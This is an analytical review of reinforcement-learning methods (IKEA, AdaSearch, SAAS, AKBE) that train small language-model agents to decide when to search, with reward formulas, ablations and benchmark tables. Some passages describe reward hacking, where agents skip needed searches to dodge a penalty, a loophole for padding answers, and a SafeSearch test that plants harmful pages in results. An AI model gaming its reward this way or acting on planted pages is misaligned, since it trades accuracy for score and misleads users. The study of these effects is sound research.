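Huang and colleagues tested what the parts of IKEA contribute by retraining the instruction-tuned 3B agent with pieces of the reward removed and with training sets of only one difficulty.

Two scores in IKEA's results are misprinted as fractions instead of percentages. The version without the consolation is listed at 0.21 on hard 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, and the version trained only on hard questions at 0.35 on hard PopQA questions, while the other scores run from about 15 to 80. Neither can be a percentage, because with 512 questions one correct answer is 0.20% and two are 0.39%. The scores must be 21% and 35%. The paper's averages include the misprinted values. Correcting them raises the average from 43.2% to about 45.8% for the version without the consolation, and from 41.9% to about 46.2% for the version trained only on hard questions.

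The table uses the corrected scores, again averaged over the four tests.

| Version of the 3B agent | Easy: EM | Hard: EM | Easy: searches | Hard: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKEA | 70.4% | 26.5% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| No boundary reward | 67.7% | 29.4% | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| No consolation | 65.7% | 25.8% | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Only easy training questions | 66.6% | 19.9% | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Only hard training questions | 63.0% | 29.4% | 1.41 | 1.47 |

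The boundary reward cut searches by over 40% with almost no change in average accuracy. Full IKEA made 1.07 searches per question and scored 48.41%, while the agent trained without the reward made 1.86 and scored 48.56%. Without the reward, searches kept rising during training, even though the agent was prompted to prefer zero.

The average hides that the boundary reward raised accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions and lowered it by 2.9 on hard ones. Most of the loss was on hard multi-hop questions. Accuracy fell from 25.6% to 20.1% on those from HotpotQA and from 25.2% to 20.7% on those from 2WikiMultiHopQA, as the agent's searches per question dropped from more than two to just over one. A question that combines two unfamiliar facts often needs two searches, and the shrinking bonus discourages the second.

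This comparison also casts doubt on whether the boundary reward explains IKEA's advantage over Search-R1. The agent trained without that reward learns from outcomes alone, as Search-R1 does, yet it scored 2.7 points higher than the Search-R1 agent that Huang and colleagues trained, a slightly larger lead than IKEA's own. On the 3B model, at least, the gain probably comes from the prompt, the training questions or some other part of the set-up.

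Removing only the consolation reward made the agent search less and answer less accurately. The paper reports an average of 0.89 searches for this version, but its eight separate figures average 0.76. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the agent relying on memory even for questions that need outside knowledge. That is right in a sense, but accuracy fell mainly on questions they had labelled easy, by 4.6 points, compared with less than one point on hard questions, where the agent still searched about once. Many "easy" questions are ones the model answers correctly only some of the time, so an agent that relies on memory will often get them wrong.

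The version without the consolation also showed a larger difference in searching between easy and hard questions. It made 0.56 searches per easy question and 0.97 per hard one, while full IKEA made 1.05 and 1.10. The consolation added about four times as many searches to easy questions as to hard ones, the reverse of what it was meant to do. Reinforcing search on hard questions probably made the model search more on easy ones too.

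The results for one-sided training sets only partly support the argument for an even mix. Training only on hard questions did teach the agent to search at a nearly fixed rate, about 1.4 times on easy questions and 1.5 on hard ones, and its accuracy on easy questions fell by seven points. The agent trained only on easy questions still searched more than twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones, so it had some sense of what it didn't know, and a better sense than the agent trained on the even mix. But it searched far too little overall. Its accuracy fell by 6.5 points on hard questions and, more surprisingly, by 3.8 points on easy ones, which again suggests that the model could not reliably recall the answers to many easy questions.

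Huang and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of repeating the training. Each difficulty level has 2,048 test questions, so a three-point difference is about 60 questions and may partly reflect luck in a single training run. The differences in search counts are much larger and harder to attribute to luck.

### A re-run with longer training

A re-run by Lin and colleagues suggests that the 3B agents barely distinguished easy from hard questions partly because their training was too short and not forceful enough. They trained IKEA on the same instruction-tuned 3B model and measured search-decision F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well an agent picks out the questions it could answer without searching. IKEA scored 12.4 with Huang and colleagues' training settings and 47.6 with longer, more forceful training.

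| Training settings | EM | Search-decision F1 | Precision | Recall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 12.4 | 42.0% | 8.0% | 1.06 |
| Longer | 35.3% | 47.6 | 45.0% | 59.5% | 0.88 |

Recall here is the share of questions answerable from the agent's memory that it did answer from memory. Precision is the share of its answers from memory that were right. With the original settings, recall was only 8%. The agent averaged 1.06 searches, almost the same as the 1.07 that Huang and colleagues reported, so their 3B agent may well have had equally low recall.

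The original training lasted 120 steps, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was still rising to its peak for the first 90. Lin and colleagues doubled the peak, reached it less than a third of the way through, and went over the training questions six times instead of about four. They conclude that the original settings leave IKEA undertrained. Early progress would be slow because an agent that starts out searching almost every time seldom produces the memory-only rollouts that the bonus needs for comparison.

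Besides the smaller bonus, their re-run differed from the original in using another prompt and a stricter division of the training questions, which counted a question as easy only if at least half of ten sampled answers were correct. These changes don't explain the jump from 12.4 to 47.6, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the training settings, but the published reward might have led to a different final score. The recall figure is also uncertain, because they give 59.5% in one place and 53.4% in another for what appears to be the same agent.

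Precision changed much less than recall. Keeping it level was some achievement, because the agent was now answering many more questions from memory, presumably including some it was less sure of. But only 45% of the longer-trained agent's answers from memory were correct by exact match, which is poor for answers it chose not to check.

IKEA would probably have done worse without its consolation reward for searching when the answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues also trained an agent whose reward for a correct answer falls by 0.05 with each search and whose reward for a wrong answer is always 0. In their version of IKEA, each search lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 0.07, so the main difference between the two reward schemes is the consolation. The agent without it had a precision of 36.1% and an overall accuracy of 33.2%. On Llama-3.2-3B, another small open model, precision was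 41.4% without the consolation and 51.4% with it. The effect was largest on questions that nobody can answer, where the agent should at least search before replying. IKEA searched on 97.0% of these, and the agent without the consolation searched on 43.3%.

These results are more favorable to the consolation than Huang and colleagues' own ablation, in which it mostly added searches to easy questions. The longer training may explain the difference. The consolation may first make the agent search on nearly every question, and the bonus may then need more time to teach it which questions it can stop searching on.

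Lin and colleagues' re-run did not reproduce IKEA's lead in accuracy over Search-R1. IKEA scored 35.3% with 0.88 searches per question, while Search-R1 scored 38.1% with 1.64. The two were nearly level on PopQA, at 44.2% and 43.9%, but IKEA fell behind on multi-hop questions, by 4.9 points on HotpotQA and 4.6 on MuSiQue. The boundary reward had similarly lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' agent on hard multi-hop questions. Lin and colleagues object that rewards like IKEA's give credit to a whole rollout at once, so an agent can earn more by searching less without getting better at judging whether a particular question needs a search.

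## AdaSearch: training the decision to search separately from answering

Lin, Chen and colleagues released AdaSearch in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. The method trains the decision to search as a separate task from answering. The agent first says whether it knows enough to answer a question. If it says yes, it answers from memory, and if it says no, it uses the search engine. The decision and the answer each receive a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no search bonus to balance against the reward for a correct answer.

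### Two stages of training

Stage 1 trains one model to answer in two ways. One prompt asks it to reason and answer from memory, and the other lets it search, using a lightly adapted version of Search-R1's prompt. For each question, the model produces ten rollouts under the memory prompt and five under the search prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares each rollout only with others under the same prompt, so successful searches don't lower the relative score of attempts to answer from memory.

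After this stage, the model answers from memory about as well as a model trained only to do that, and it answers with search about as well as Search-R1. Memory-only training raised average EM over seven benchmarks from 19.1% to 23.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 22.0% to 29.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than better recall. Either way, a measurement of how well the model answers from memory would be out of date after stage 1 if it was taken before that stage.

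Stage 2 teaches the model to judge its own knowledge:

1. The stage 1 model answers each training question K times from memory. Its solve rate, *p*, is the share of those answers that contain the reference answer.
2. The training program gives the question a knowledge label, "yes" if *p* is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise.
3. A third prompt asks the model whether its knowledge is sufficient. The model reasons step by step and then writes yes or no.
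4. A verdict that matches the label earns 1, and any other verdict earns 0. GRPO compares five verdicts on the same question.

In the earlier hypothetical group of five rollouts, three relied on memory and one of those was correct. If those three were the K samples, the solve rate would be one in three and the label would be "no". If three of the five verdicts are then "no" and two are "yes", the "no" verdicts get an advantage of +0.82 and the "yes" verdicts get −1.22. The one lucky answer earned the highest reward under R1-Searcher++, but here one correct answer out of three isn't enough to make the label "yes".

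The label is still fairly lenient. A question counts as known even if the model gets it wrong half the time, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, while the final tests require an exact match.

### The decision comes first

Given a question, the trained agent first judges whether it can answer from memory. It then uses the memory prompt if the verdict is "yes" and the search prompt if it is "no".

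AdaSearch's agent was asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes. It recalled Christian Louboutin, judged its knowledge sufficient and answered correctly, whereas Search-R1 looked the name up. When asked which civil parish in Lincolnshire contains the village of Southrey, AdaSearch's agent judged that it did not know, searched, and found Bardney. An agent trained with a penalty on searches answered both questions from memory and got both wrong, naming Alexander McQueen and a place called Little Sleaford.

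False beliefs can lead the agent to decide wrongly that it doesn't need to search. Asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, the agent misremembered the author, Mary Elizabeth Braddon, as "Mrs. Wilkie Collins", declared its knowledge sufficient and gave that answer.

A correct decision to search does not guarantee a correct answer. Asked when the director of *Panic 5 Bravo* was born, the agent correctly judged that it did not know. Its search returned a different film called *Panic*, and the agent then looked up that film's director.

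The agent gives one verdict for the whole question, which is a limitation on multi-hop questions. If it knows only one of the two facts it needs, the right verdict is "no", and it then answers in a mode trained only on outcomes. That training doesn't discourage it from looking up the fact it already knows, or from searching again after it has enough evidence. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for faults such as duplicate queries.

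### Search-decision F1

Lin and colleagues use search-decision F1 to compare how well agents decide whether to search. The metric treats each decision as a classification, with "search not needed" as the positive class.

| | Memory suffices | Memory does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent answers from memory** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Agent searches** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

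The score is

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the two measures used in the re-run of IKEA. A false positive is a case of under-search, and a false negative is a needless search.

Suppose an agent can answer four of ten questions from memory. It answers five without searching, getting three right and two wrong, and searches on the other five, including one it could have answered from memory. Its score is 6 / (6 + 2 + 1), or 66.7. The table compares it with two agents that have the same memory but whose decision to search doesn't depend on whether they know the answer.

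| Agent | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches selectively | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 66.7 |
| Always searches | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Never searches | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 57.1 |

An agent that always searches has no true positives, so it scores zero however accurate its answers are. Search-R1 scores 0.1 on Qwen2.5-3B because it almost never relies on memory, which is also clear from its search count.

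The never-searching agent scores nearly as well as the selective one, although it gets six of the ten questions wrong. The formula leaves out true negatives, so an agent that searches when it should gets no direct credit and only avoids a false positive. The score therefore favours agents that tend to answer from memory, and a high score should be read alongside accuracy.

Lin and colleagues list agents that cannot search with an F1 equal to their EM, apparently by a separate convention. They list the Qwen agent trained only to answer from memory at 23.1, but the formula above would give it about 36. An agent that never decides whether to search could therefore cover much of the gap between Search-R1's 0.1 and AdaSearch's 54.0.

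Scores for different base models are not comparable, because a model that knows more has more positives. By the same formula, a never-searching Llama agent would score about 44, eight points more than a never-searching Qwen agent, though it would be no better at judging when to search. Even agents built on the same base model have slightly different numbers of positives, since training changes what each can recall.

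Another problem is that the reference label for whether memory "suffices" on a test question depends on a single answer given without search, although Lin and colleagues could sample several in training. Asked for the occupation of Javier Alva Orlandini, AdaSearch's agent wrote that it had no information about him and searched. With search switched off, it wrote that he was a Mexican politician, added that it could not be certain, and answered "politician". Orlandini was Peruvian, but the answer matched the reference answer, so the paper presents the search as overuse, though most people would call it sensible.

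### Two simpler rewards for comparison

Lin and colleagues built two other rewards to compare with AdaSearch, besides retraining IKEA. The first, Naive Shaping, is the reward without a consolation that they set against IKEA. For a rollout with *n* searches,

R = 1 − 0.05n if the answer is correct; otherwise 0

AdaSearch describes Naive Shaping as conceptually identical to OTC and R1-Searcher++. Naive Shaping is close to OTC, but R1-Searcher++ gives its bonus only to the correct rollouts with the fewest searches, and that bonus can reach 2. Naive Shaping's results are therefore weak evidence about R1-Searcher++.

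The agent trained with Naive Shaping made the fewest searches of all and often answered from memory when it should have searched, even though the average rewards alone give it little incentive to guess. If one search leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, searching earns 0.855 on average, so answering from memory earns more only when the memory is right more than 85.5% of the time.

GRPO's normalisation may explain the discrepancy. When every rollout on a question is correct, normalisation turns even a small deduction for searching into a full-sized push against it, as with IKEA. When every rollout is wrong, they all earn 0, so there is no push towards searching. The model could then learn to skip searches on questions it can answer unaided and carry that habit over to questions it can't.

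The second comparison reward, Decision Shaping, uses a knowledge label, as AdaSearch does, but adds it to the reward for the answer:

R = 1 if the answer is correct, plus 0.5 if the decision to search matches the label

The label comes from the base model's solve rate before reinforcement learning, again with a threshold of 0.5, and never changes. The possible rewards are as follows.

| | Label: known | Label: not known |
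|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong from memory | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct after searching | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong after searching | 0 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer from memory earns 0.5 if the question is labelled "known", meaning that the model knows the answer. If searches succeed 90% of the time, the agent earns more on such a question by answering from memory whenever its memory is right more than 40% of the time. Labelling a question "known" by mistake can therefore train the agent to answer from memory when searching would be more accurate.

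Lin and colleagues suspect that the labels become wrong during training as the model's solve rates change. This is plausible, because many more questions became answerable without search in the training run that Tang and colleagues studied. AdaSearch also fixes its labels in advance, but only after stage 1, when most of the change in the model's answers has happened. A variant that relabelled questions throughout training did slightly worse than the two-stage version.

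### Better decisions, at a small cost in accuracy

The main tests covered NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. For each base model, all the trained agents learned from the same 8,192 questions. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks, except for search counts, which are averaged over all questions.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B: EM | F1 | Searches | Llama-3.2-3B: EM | F1 |
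|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1 | 1.64 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 1.08 | 39.0% | 60.6 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7 | 0.88 | 37.5% | 57.0 |
| Decision Shaping | 34.1% | 51.3 | 1.00 | 36.6% | 55.8 |
| Naive Shaping | 33.2% | 47.3 | 0.77 | 36.2% | 53.4 |

On the Qwen model, AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was 2.1 points less accurate. At Google's price of $5 per 1,000 queries, the searches for the whole test would cost about $279 instead of $424. Average response time fell by 20%, even though the agent has to write out whether it needs to search before it starts answering.

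AdaSearch had the highest decision F1 on both base models and the highest accuracy of the four agents that search selectively. On Qwen, however, its accuracy lead over IKEA depends on Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions. IKEA did better on all three single-fact benchmarks, by 3.5 points on NQ, 2.7 on TriviaQA and 1.4 on PopQA. AdaSearch did better on all four multi-hop benchmarks. Its largest lead was 4.8 points on Bamboogle, a difference of six answers. Without Bamboogle, the two agents are level at 37.3%, and IKEA made fewer searches.

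The Llama results are more convincing. AdaSearch was more accurate than IKEA on every benchmark except PopQA and had a higher decision F1 on all seven.

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, comparing AdaSearch only with Search-R1 and Naive Shaping. AdaSearch scored about 60 points higher than Search-R1 on decision F1. It beat Naive Shaping by 4.2 points on F1 and by 2.1 points on EM. Lin and colleagues did not train a larger model.

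Naive Shaping was the least accurate of the trained search agents on both 3B models. Raising its penalty per search from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the average number of searches from 0.77 to 0.67 and lowered EM from 33.2% to 32.1%. But decision F1 rose from 47.3 to 48.7, because the agent relied on memory for more of the questions it could answer without searching. Chen and colleagues also found lower accuracy with fewer searches when they re-ran OTC on Qwen3-4B. OTC made the fewest searches but scored 41.3% on multi-hop questions, compared with 45.4% for Search-R1.

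Reasoning before deciding whether to search seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues replaced stage 2 with supervised training that taught the model to write yes or no without reasoning first. On Llama, this version was worse than AdaSearch on both measures, at 36.6% EM and 55.6 F1. On Qwen, its F1 fell to 51.1, but its EM was a point higher than AdaSearch's, at 37.0%. The loss in F1 was larger on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, whose questions were not used in training, so reasoning may matter most on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

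### The number of samples and the threshold

More samples per question give a more reliable estimate of the solve rate, and both EM and decision F1 improved as the number of samples, K, rose. But a single sample worked almost as well, with 35.1% EM and a decision F1 of 52.1. Lin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more uniform, so one answer usually represents the rest.

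The reward could also explain this. With one sample, the label is "yes" with probability *p*. A "yes" verdict earns *p* on average and a "no" earns 1 − *p*, so "yes" earns more exactly when *p* is above one half, which is the same rule as with many samples. Individual labels are noisier, but the noise does not bias the model towards either verdict.

The threshold has little effect on F1 until it becomes strict.

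| Threshold | EM | Decision F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.8% | 53.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 34.1% | 53.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 54.0 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 36.2% | 53.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 36.8% | 46.2 | 1.21 |

At 0.9, the agent says "yes" only to questions it almost always gets right. Lin and colleagues treat the fall in F1 as a sign that the agent searches too much. But this version was also the most accurate, and it still made 26% fewer searches than Search-R1. Someone who minds a wrong answer more than an extra search would probably choose it.

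A higher F1 does not always come with higher accuracy or fewer searches, either. With its bonus reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, Decision Shaping reached 36.2% EM with 1.12 searches per question, the same as AdaSearch at a threshold of 0.7. AdaSearch was still better at choosing which questions to answer from memory, as measured by F1 (53.2 versus 49.5). AdaSearch's 1.9-point EM lead over Decision Shaping in the main results thus depends partly on the size of the bonus.

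### Stated judgements and harmful pages

An explicit verdict should also make it easier to see why an agent did or did not search. Lin and colleagues had two other models check whether the agents' reasoning on 500 NQ questions contained an explicit judgement about the agent's own knowledge. Recalling some facts and then answering did not count.

GPT-5.4-mini found such a judgement in 44.2% of AdaSearch's rollouts, 10.0% of IKEA's and 7.4% of Search-R1's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar figures. AdaSearch had an advantage because one of its prompts asks for this judgement, and 44% seems rather low given that prompt. Decision Shaping reached 35.8% without such a prompt, so rewarding the decision may itself lead a model to discuss what it knows.

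These figures measure whether the agent states a judgement, and the judgement can be wrong, as with *Lady Audley's Secret*. This yes-or-no judgement controls what happens next, but the reasoning written before it may not be what produced it.

Searching less also reduces an agent's exposure to bad pages. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents by adding one unreliable page to the genuine results of their first search, then checking whether the final response shows the intended harm. It did in 76.7% of cases for AdaSearch, compared with 91.7% for an agent that does not decide separately whether to search. The test has 60 cases for each type of risk, and on 60 cases those rates equal 46 and 55 harmful responses.

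AdaSearch's training includes nothing about resisting misleading results, so it presumably did better because it sometimes never saw the planted page. But Dong and colleagues set their threats after the models' training data ends, so an agent may be right to search on some of the questions. An answer from memory would avoid the planted page but could be out of date.

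## SAAS and AKBE: measuring what the model knows again at every training step

AdaSearch fixes its knowledge labels after its first stage of training. SAAS (Tang et al.) and AKBE (Chen et al.), two methods from May 2026, instead use on-policy labels, which are measured from the current model throughout training. Each time a question comes up, the model attempts it several times with a search engine and several times without. If attempts without search succeed, the model probably didn't need to search, but if only the attempts with search succeed, it probably did. SAAS uses this comparison to decide which searches to penalize, while AKBE uses it to pick one good rollout for the model to imitate.

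### A boundary that moves

Tang and colleagues designed SAAS in response to two observations from their training runs. The share of questions their agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, and the run with a fixed penalty on every search collapsed around step 250.

The first observation likely arises because reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang et al., 2026) trained models to answer single-fact questions from memory, without reasoning first. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.4% to 34.1% on NQ, even though the test excluded any question about a fact in the training data. The untrained model could usually find the same answers when given 256 attempts at each question, so training had mostly made rare correct answers common rather than adding new facts. The trained model also correctly answered 6% to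 13% of the questions that the untrained model had missed in all 128 sampled attempts. Repeated failure before training is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact.

The collapse is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues attribute it to reward hacking, in which the agent learned to avoid the penalty by skipping searches it needed. Their agent without the penalty did not collapse, which supports this explanation. But search can also disappear when nothing penalizes it. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a multi-agent system whose searcher learned from an outcome reward alone. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search jumped from 0.5% to 100%, and EM fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, also reports that outcome rewards can suppress tool use. One collapsed training run therefore can't establish that the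 penalty was the cause, though it is a plausible one.

### How SAAS labels and rewards a question

SAAS samples eight rollouts per question, four with search available and four without, and sorts the question into one of three classes:

- No search needed: at least two of the four attempts without search are correct.
- Search needed: no attempt without search is correct, but at least one with search is.
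- Undetermined: anything else, which means either exactly one correct attempt without search or eight failures.

The basic reward is the word-overlap F1 score, not AdaSearch's search-decision F1. If the overlap is perfect, SAAS also subtracts a penalty that depends on the class. For a rollout with N searches, the penalty is

- no search needed: 0.05 × N
- search needed: 0.05 × max(0, N − N_min)
- undetermined: 0

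N_min is the fewest searches in any correct rollout with search available. On a question that needs searching, the agent can therefore make that many searches without a penalty.

The table shows one hypothetical question from each class. It includes only the four rollouts with search available, since the penalty never affects the other four.

| Class | Correct without search | Searches with search available | Rewards | Advantages |
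|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search needed | 3 of 4 | 0, 1, 1, 3 (all correct) | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95, 0.85 | +1.15, +0.23, +0.23, −1.61 |
| Search needed | 0 of 4 | 2, 2, 4 (correct), 1 (wrong) | 1.00, 1.00, 0.90, 0 | +0.65, +0.65, +0.42, −1.72 |
| Undetermined | 1 of 4 | 0, 1, 3 (correct), 0 (wrong) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

On the first question, the rollout with three searches gets a strongly negative advantage because GRPO's normalisation magnifies small differences in reward, as it does with IKEA. On the second question, the wrong answer has the largest effect on the advantages, and the two surplus searches lower the third rollout's advantage only slightly. On the undetermined question, searches are not penalised, so an agent whose memory is only occasionally right can still look things up.

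SAAS calculates advantages separately for rollouts with and without search. As in AdaSearch's first stage, successful searches therefore don't lower the advantages of attempts to answer from memory. The separate calculation also means that SAAS trains the model to answer from memory while measuring whether it can, and this training may itself help change which questions the model can answer without searching.

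Penalizing searches only when the answer is fully correct removes one easy way to game the reward, because an agent that is going to get a question wrong gains nothing by searching less. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar condition. Its method rewards an agent for searching when it believes it can't answer yet and for answering when it believes it can, but normally only if the final answer is correct. When wrong answers could also earn this reward, average accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6% and searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 per question.

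The condition leaves a small loophole in SAAS, because an agent that has searched too much can score slightly higher by padding its answer. Suppose a question needs no search, but the agent has made the maximum of five. The exact answer then earns only 0.75 after the penalty. If the reference answer has two words and the agent adds a third, the overlap score is 0.8, and no penalty applies because the match is imperfect. This can matter only after many searches, and the reported results show no sign that agents exploited it.

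Training has two stages. In the first, the reward is the overlap score alone, so that the agent learns to use the search engine before penalties discourage searching. Tang and colleagues add the penalties when accuracy on validation questions stops improving. On the 3B model, the average number of searches climbed to about 2.0 in the first stage and dropped below 1.0 in the second. The overlap score dipped briefly and then held steady.

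### What SAAS saves, and what it costs

Tang and colleagues trained on NQ and HotpotQA and tested on the same seven benchmarks as AdaSearch, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

| Model | Agent | Judged accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
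| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome reward only | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On the 3B model, SAAS was 4.6 points more accurate than Search-R1 and made 23% fewer searches. On the 7B model, SAAS was 1.1 points less accurate than HiPRAG and made 56% fewer searches.

The rows marked "outcome reward only" are a better baseline for testing the penalties, because they come from the group's own training set-up. The agent trained with only the outcome reward was more accurate than SAAS on both models, and it beat Search-R1 by more than SAAS did. SAAS's lead over Search-R1 therefore comes from the set-up rather than from what SAAS teaches about when to search. Compared with the outcome-only agent, SAAS halved the number of searches on the 3B model and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On the 7B model, it cut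 searches by two thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On Qwen3-4B, searches fell by 43% and accuracy by 0.8 points.

The 7B model's accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it fell more on multi-hop questions. It barely changed on the three single-fact benchmarks, and dropped by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. Searches on HotpotQA fell from 3.02 per question to 0.96, and some of the searches removed were evidently useful. IKEA also lost accuracy on multi-hop questions, but its reward discouraged a second search on every question, whereas SAAS is meant to exempt questions that need one. The exemption depends on N_min, which can be set by a single short rollout that reaches the right answer by luck.

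The 7B agent trained with SAAS searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer unaided, compared with 100% for the agent trained on outcomes. Its rate ranged from 29.4% on TriviaQA to 78.0% on MuSiQue. The 3B model averaged 60.6%. A 7B agent that had only imitated its own correct rollouts searched on 52.5% of such questions, so by this measure SAAS did only a little better than a much simpler method. SAAS had a clearer lead overall, with accuracy 3.0 points higher and 0.59 fewer searches per question. It was also better at stopping, with 6.3% of its searches redundant by the group's test, against 14.8% for the imitating agent.

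When Tang and colleagues dropped the two-stage schedule and applied the penalties from the start on the 3B model, searches fell from 1.13 to 0.95 and accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from searching, so even a small penalty can make it search less. Setting the labels once, before training, also lowered accuracy, but by less.

The results for the threshold are odder. SAAS requires two correct attempts out of four before it treats a question as known.

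| Correct attempts required | Judged accuracy (3B) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1% |
| 2 | 45.8% |
| 3 | 43.7% |
| 4 | 43.0% |

The drop at one makes sense, because a single lucky guess is then enough to trigger the penalty on searching. Accuracy also fell at thresholds of three and four, while searches stayed about the same. This is harder to explain, because a higher threshold puts fewer questions in the "no search needed" class and leaves more undetermined, with no penalty, which should move accuracy towards the 46.5% of the agent trained on outcomes. Tang and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold makes the labels less stable. Variation between training runs could also explain the fall, in which case differences of two or three points elsewhere in their results deserve some caution too.

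### AKBE: imitating an efficient rollout

AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement) samples 16 rollouts with search and 8 without. It checks only whether each set contains at least one correct answer, which gives four categories.

| Category | Any correct with search? | Any correct without search? | Rollout to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent | Yes | No | The correct one with the fewest searches |
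| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | A random correct one without search |
| Hallucination | No | Yes | A random correct one without search |
| Both wrong | No | No | None |

The reward remains a plain outcome reward based on exact match, and GRPO applies it only to the rollouts with search. AKBE then adds a second loss, L_AKBE, which works like the memorisation loss in R1-Searcher++. It is the negative log-probability of the chosen rollouts, summed over the questions that have one. The full loss is

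L = L_GRPO + 0.05 × L_AKBE

In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to name the African hip hop group that made the album *Donker Mag*. With search available, it wrote that it was not familiar with the album and looked it up. Without search, it recalled that the album was by Die Antwoord and gave the release date, so AKBE chose the rollout without search. In another example, the agent had to say whom the Baupost Group asked to run its hedge fund. Without search, it considered several financiers and answered Warren Buffett. With one search, it found the correct answer, Seth Klarman, so AKBE chose the rollout with search.

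The attempts without search use a prompt that doesn't mention a search engine. To learn to skip a search it could have made, the model would have to imitate those attempts under the prompt that offers search. The paper's formula includes only the question, so it's unclear which prompt the model sees.

Chen and colleagues argue that AKBE resists gaming because it doesn't change the reward, so an agent never earns more by searching less. When the reward depends on the number of searches, an agent can earn more by cutting searches everywhere, including where it needs them. AKBE's pressure towards efficiency comes from a specific correct rollout for each question, which includes a search if the model can't answer from memory.

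This removes one route to gaming, but AKBE can still teach an agent to search too little. Without the tool-dependent examples, the model imitates only rollouts without search. Average EM on multi-hop questions then fell to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of the agent trained on outcomes alone, and searches fell to 2.15 per question. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the weight on the second loss rose above 0.2. The balance of examples and their low weight protect the agent at least as much as leaving the reward unchanged does.

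Chen and colleagues also tried training on pairs of rollouts with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred rollout more likely and a rejected one less likely. The rejected rollout was the incorrect or inefficient attempt with the most searches. This version briefly did better than GRPO, but collapsed after step 150. Both rollouts in a pair often contained searches, so making the rejected one less likely probably made searching less likely in general. Tang and colleagues think something similar happened with their fixed penalty.

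### A correct attempt may still be a guess

AKBE treats a question as known if at least one of eight attempts without search is correct. Chen and colleagues counted the correct attempts for questions labelled as known. Early in training, the average was 5.0 of 8, and 18.1% of these questions had only one correct attempt. Late in training, the figures were 5.2 and 16.7%. They conclude that the labels are reliable, but about a third of the questions labelled as known had fewer than four correct attempts, which means the model usually got them wrong.

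Questions with only two possible answers are a particular problem because the agent can guess correctly. In the Arline Burks Gant example, where a search returned passages about someone else, the full question was whether she or the film director Maurice Pialat died first. Without search, the agent recalled that Pialat died in 2003, said it believed Burks Gant had lived until 2011, and answered Pialat. Chen and colleagues present this as correct recall, but the agent could have guessed, since the reference answer confirms only that Pialat died first, not the 2011 date.

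If a model guesses at random between two names, at least one of eight guesses will be right 99.6% of the time, so AKBE will nearly always label the question as known. SAAS will do so 69% of the time, because it requires at least two of four guesses to be right. After labeling a question as known, SAAS subtracts 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer, but an agent that guesses still loses the whole reward half the time. AKBE trains the model to imitate the correct guess, including any invented dates that led to it. The low weight limits the damage from any one example, but the loss doesn't distinguish a recalled fact from an invented one.

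### Smaller savings, and a small gain in accuracy

On Qwen3-4B, AKBE averaged 1.85 EM points higher than Search-R1 across the seven benchmarks and made 18% fewer searches. Searches fell from 3.16 to 2.60 per question on multi-hop benchmarks and from 1.41 to 1.16 on single-fact ones.

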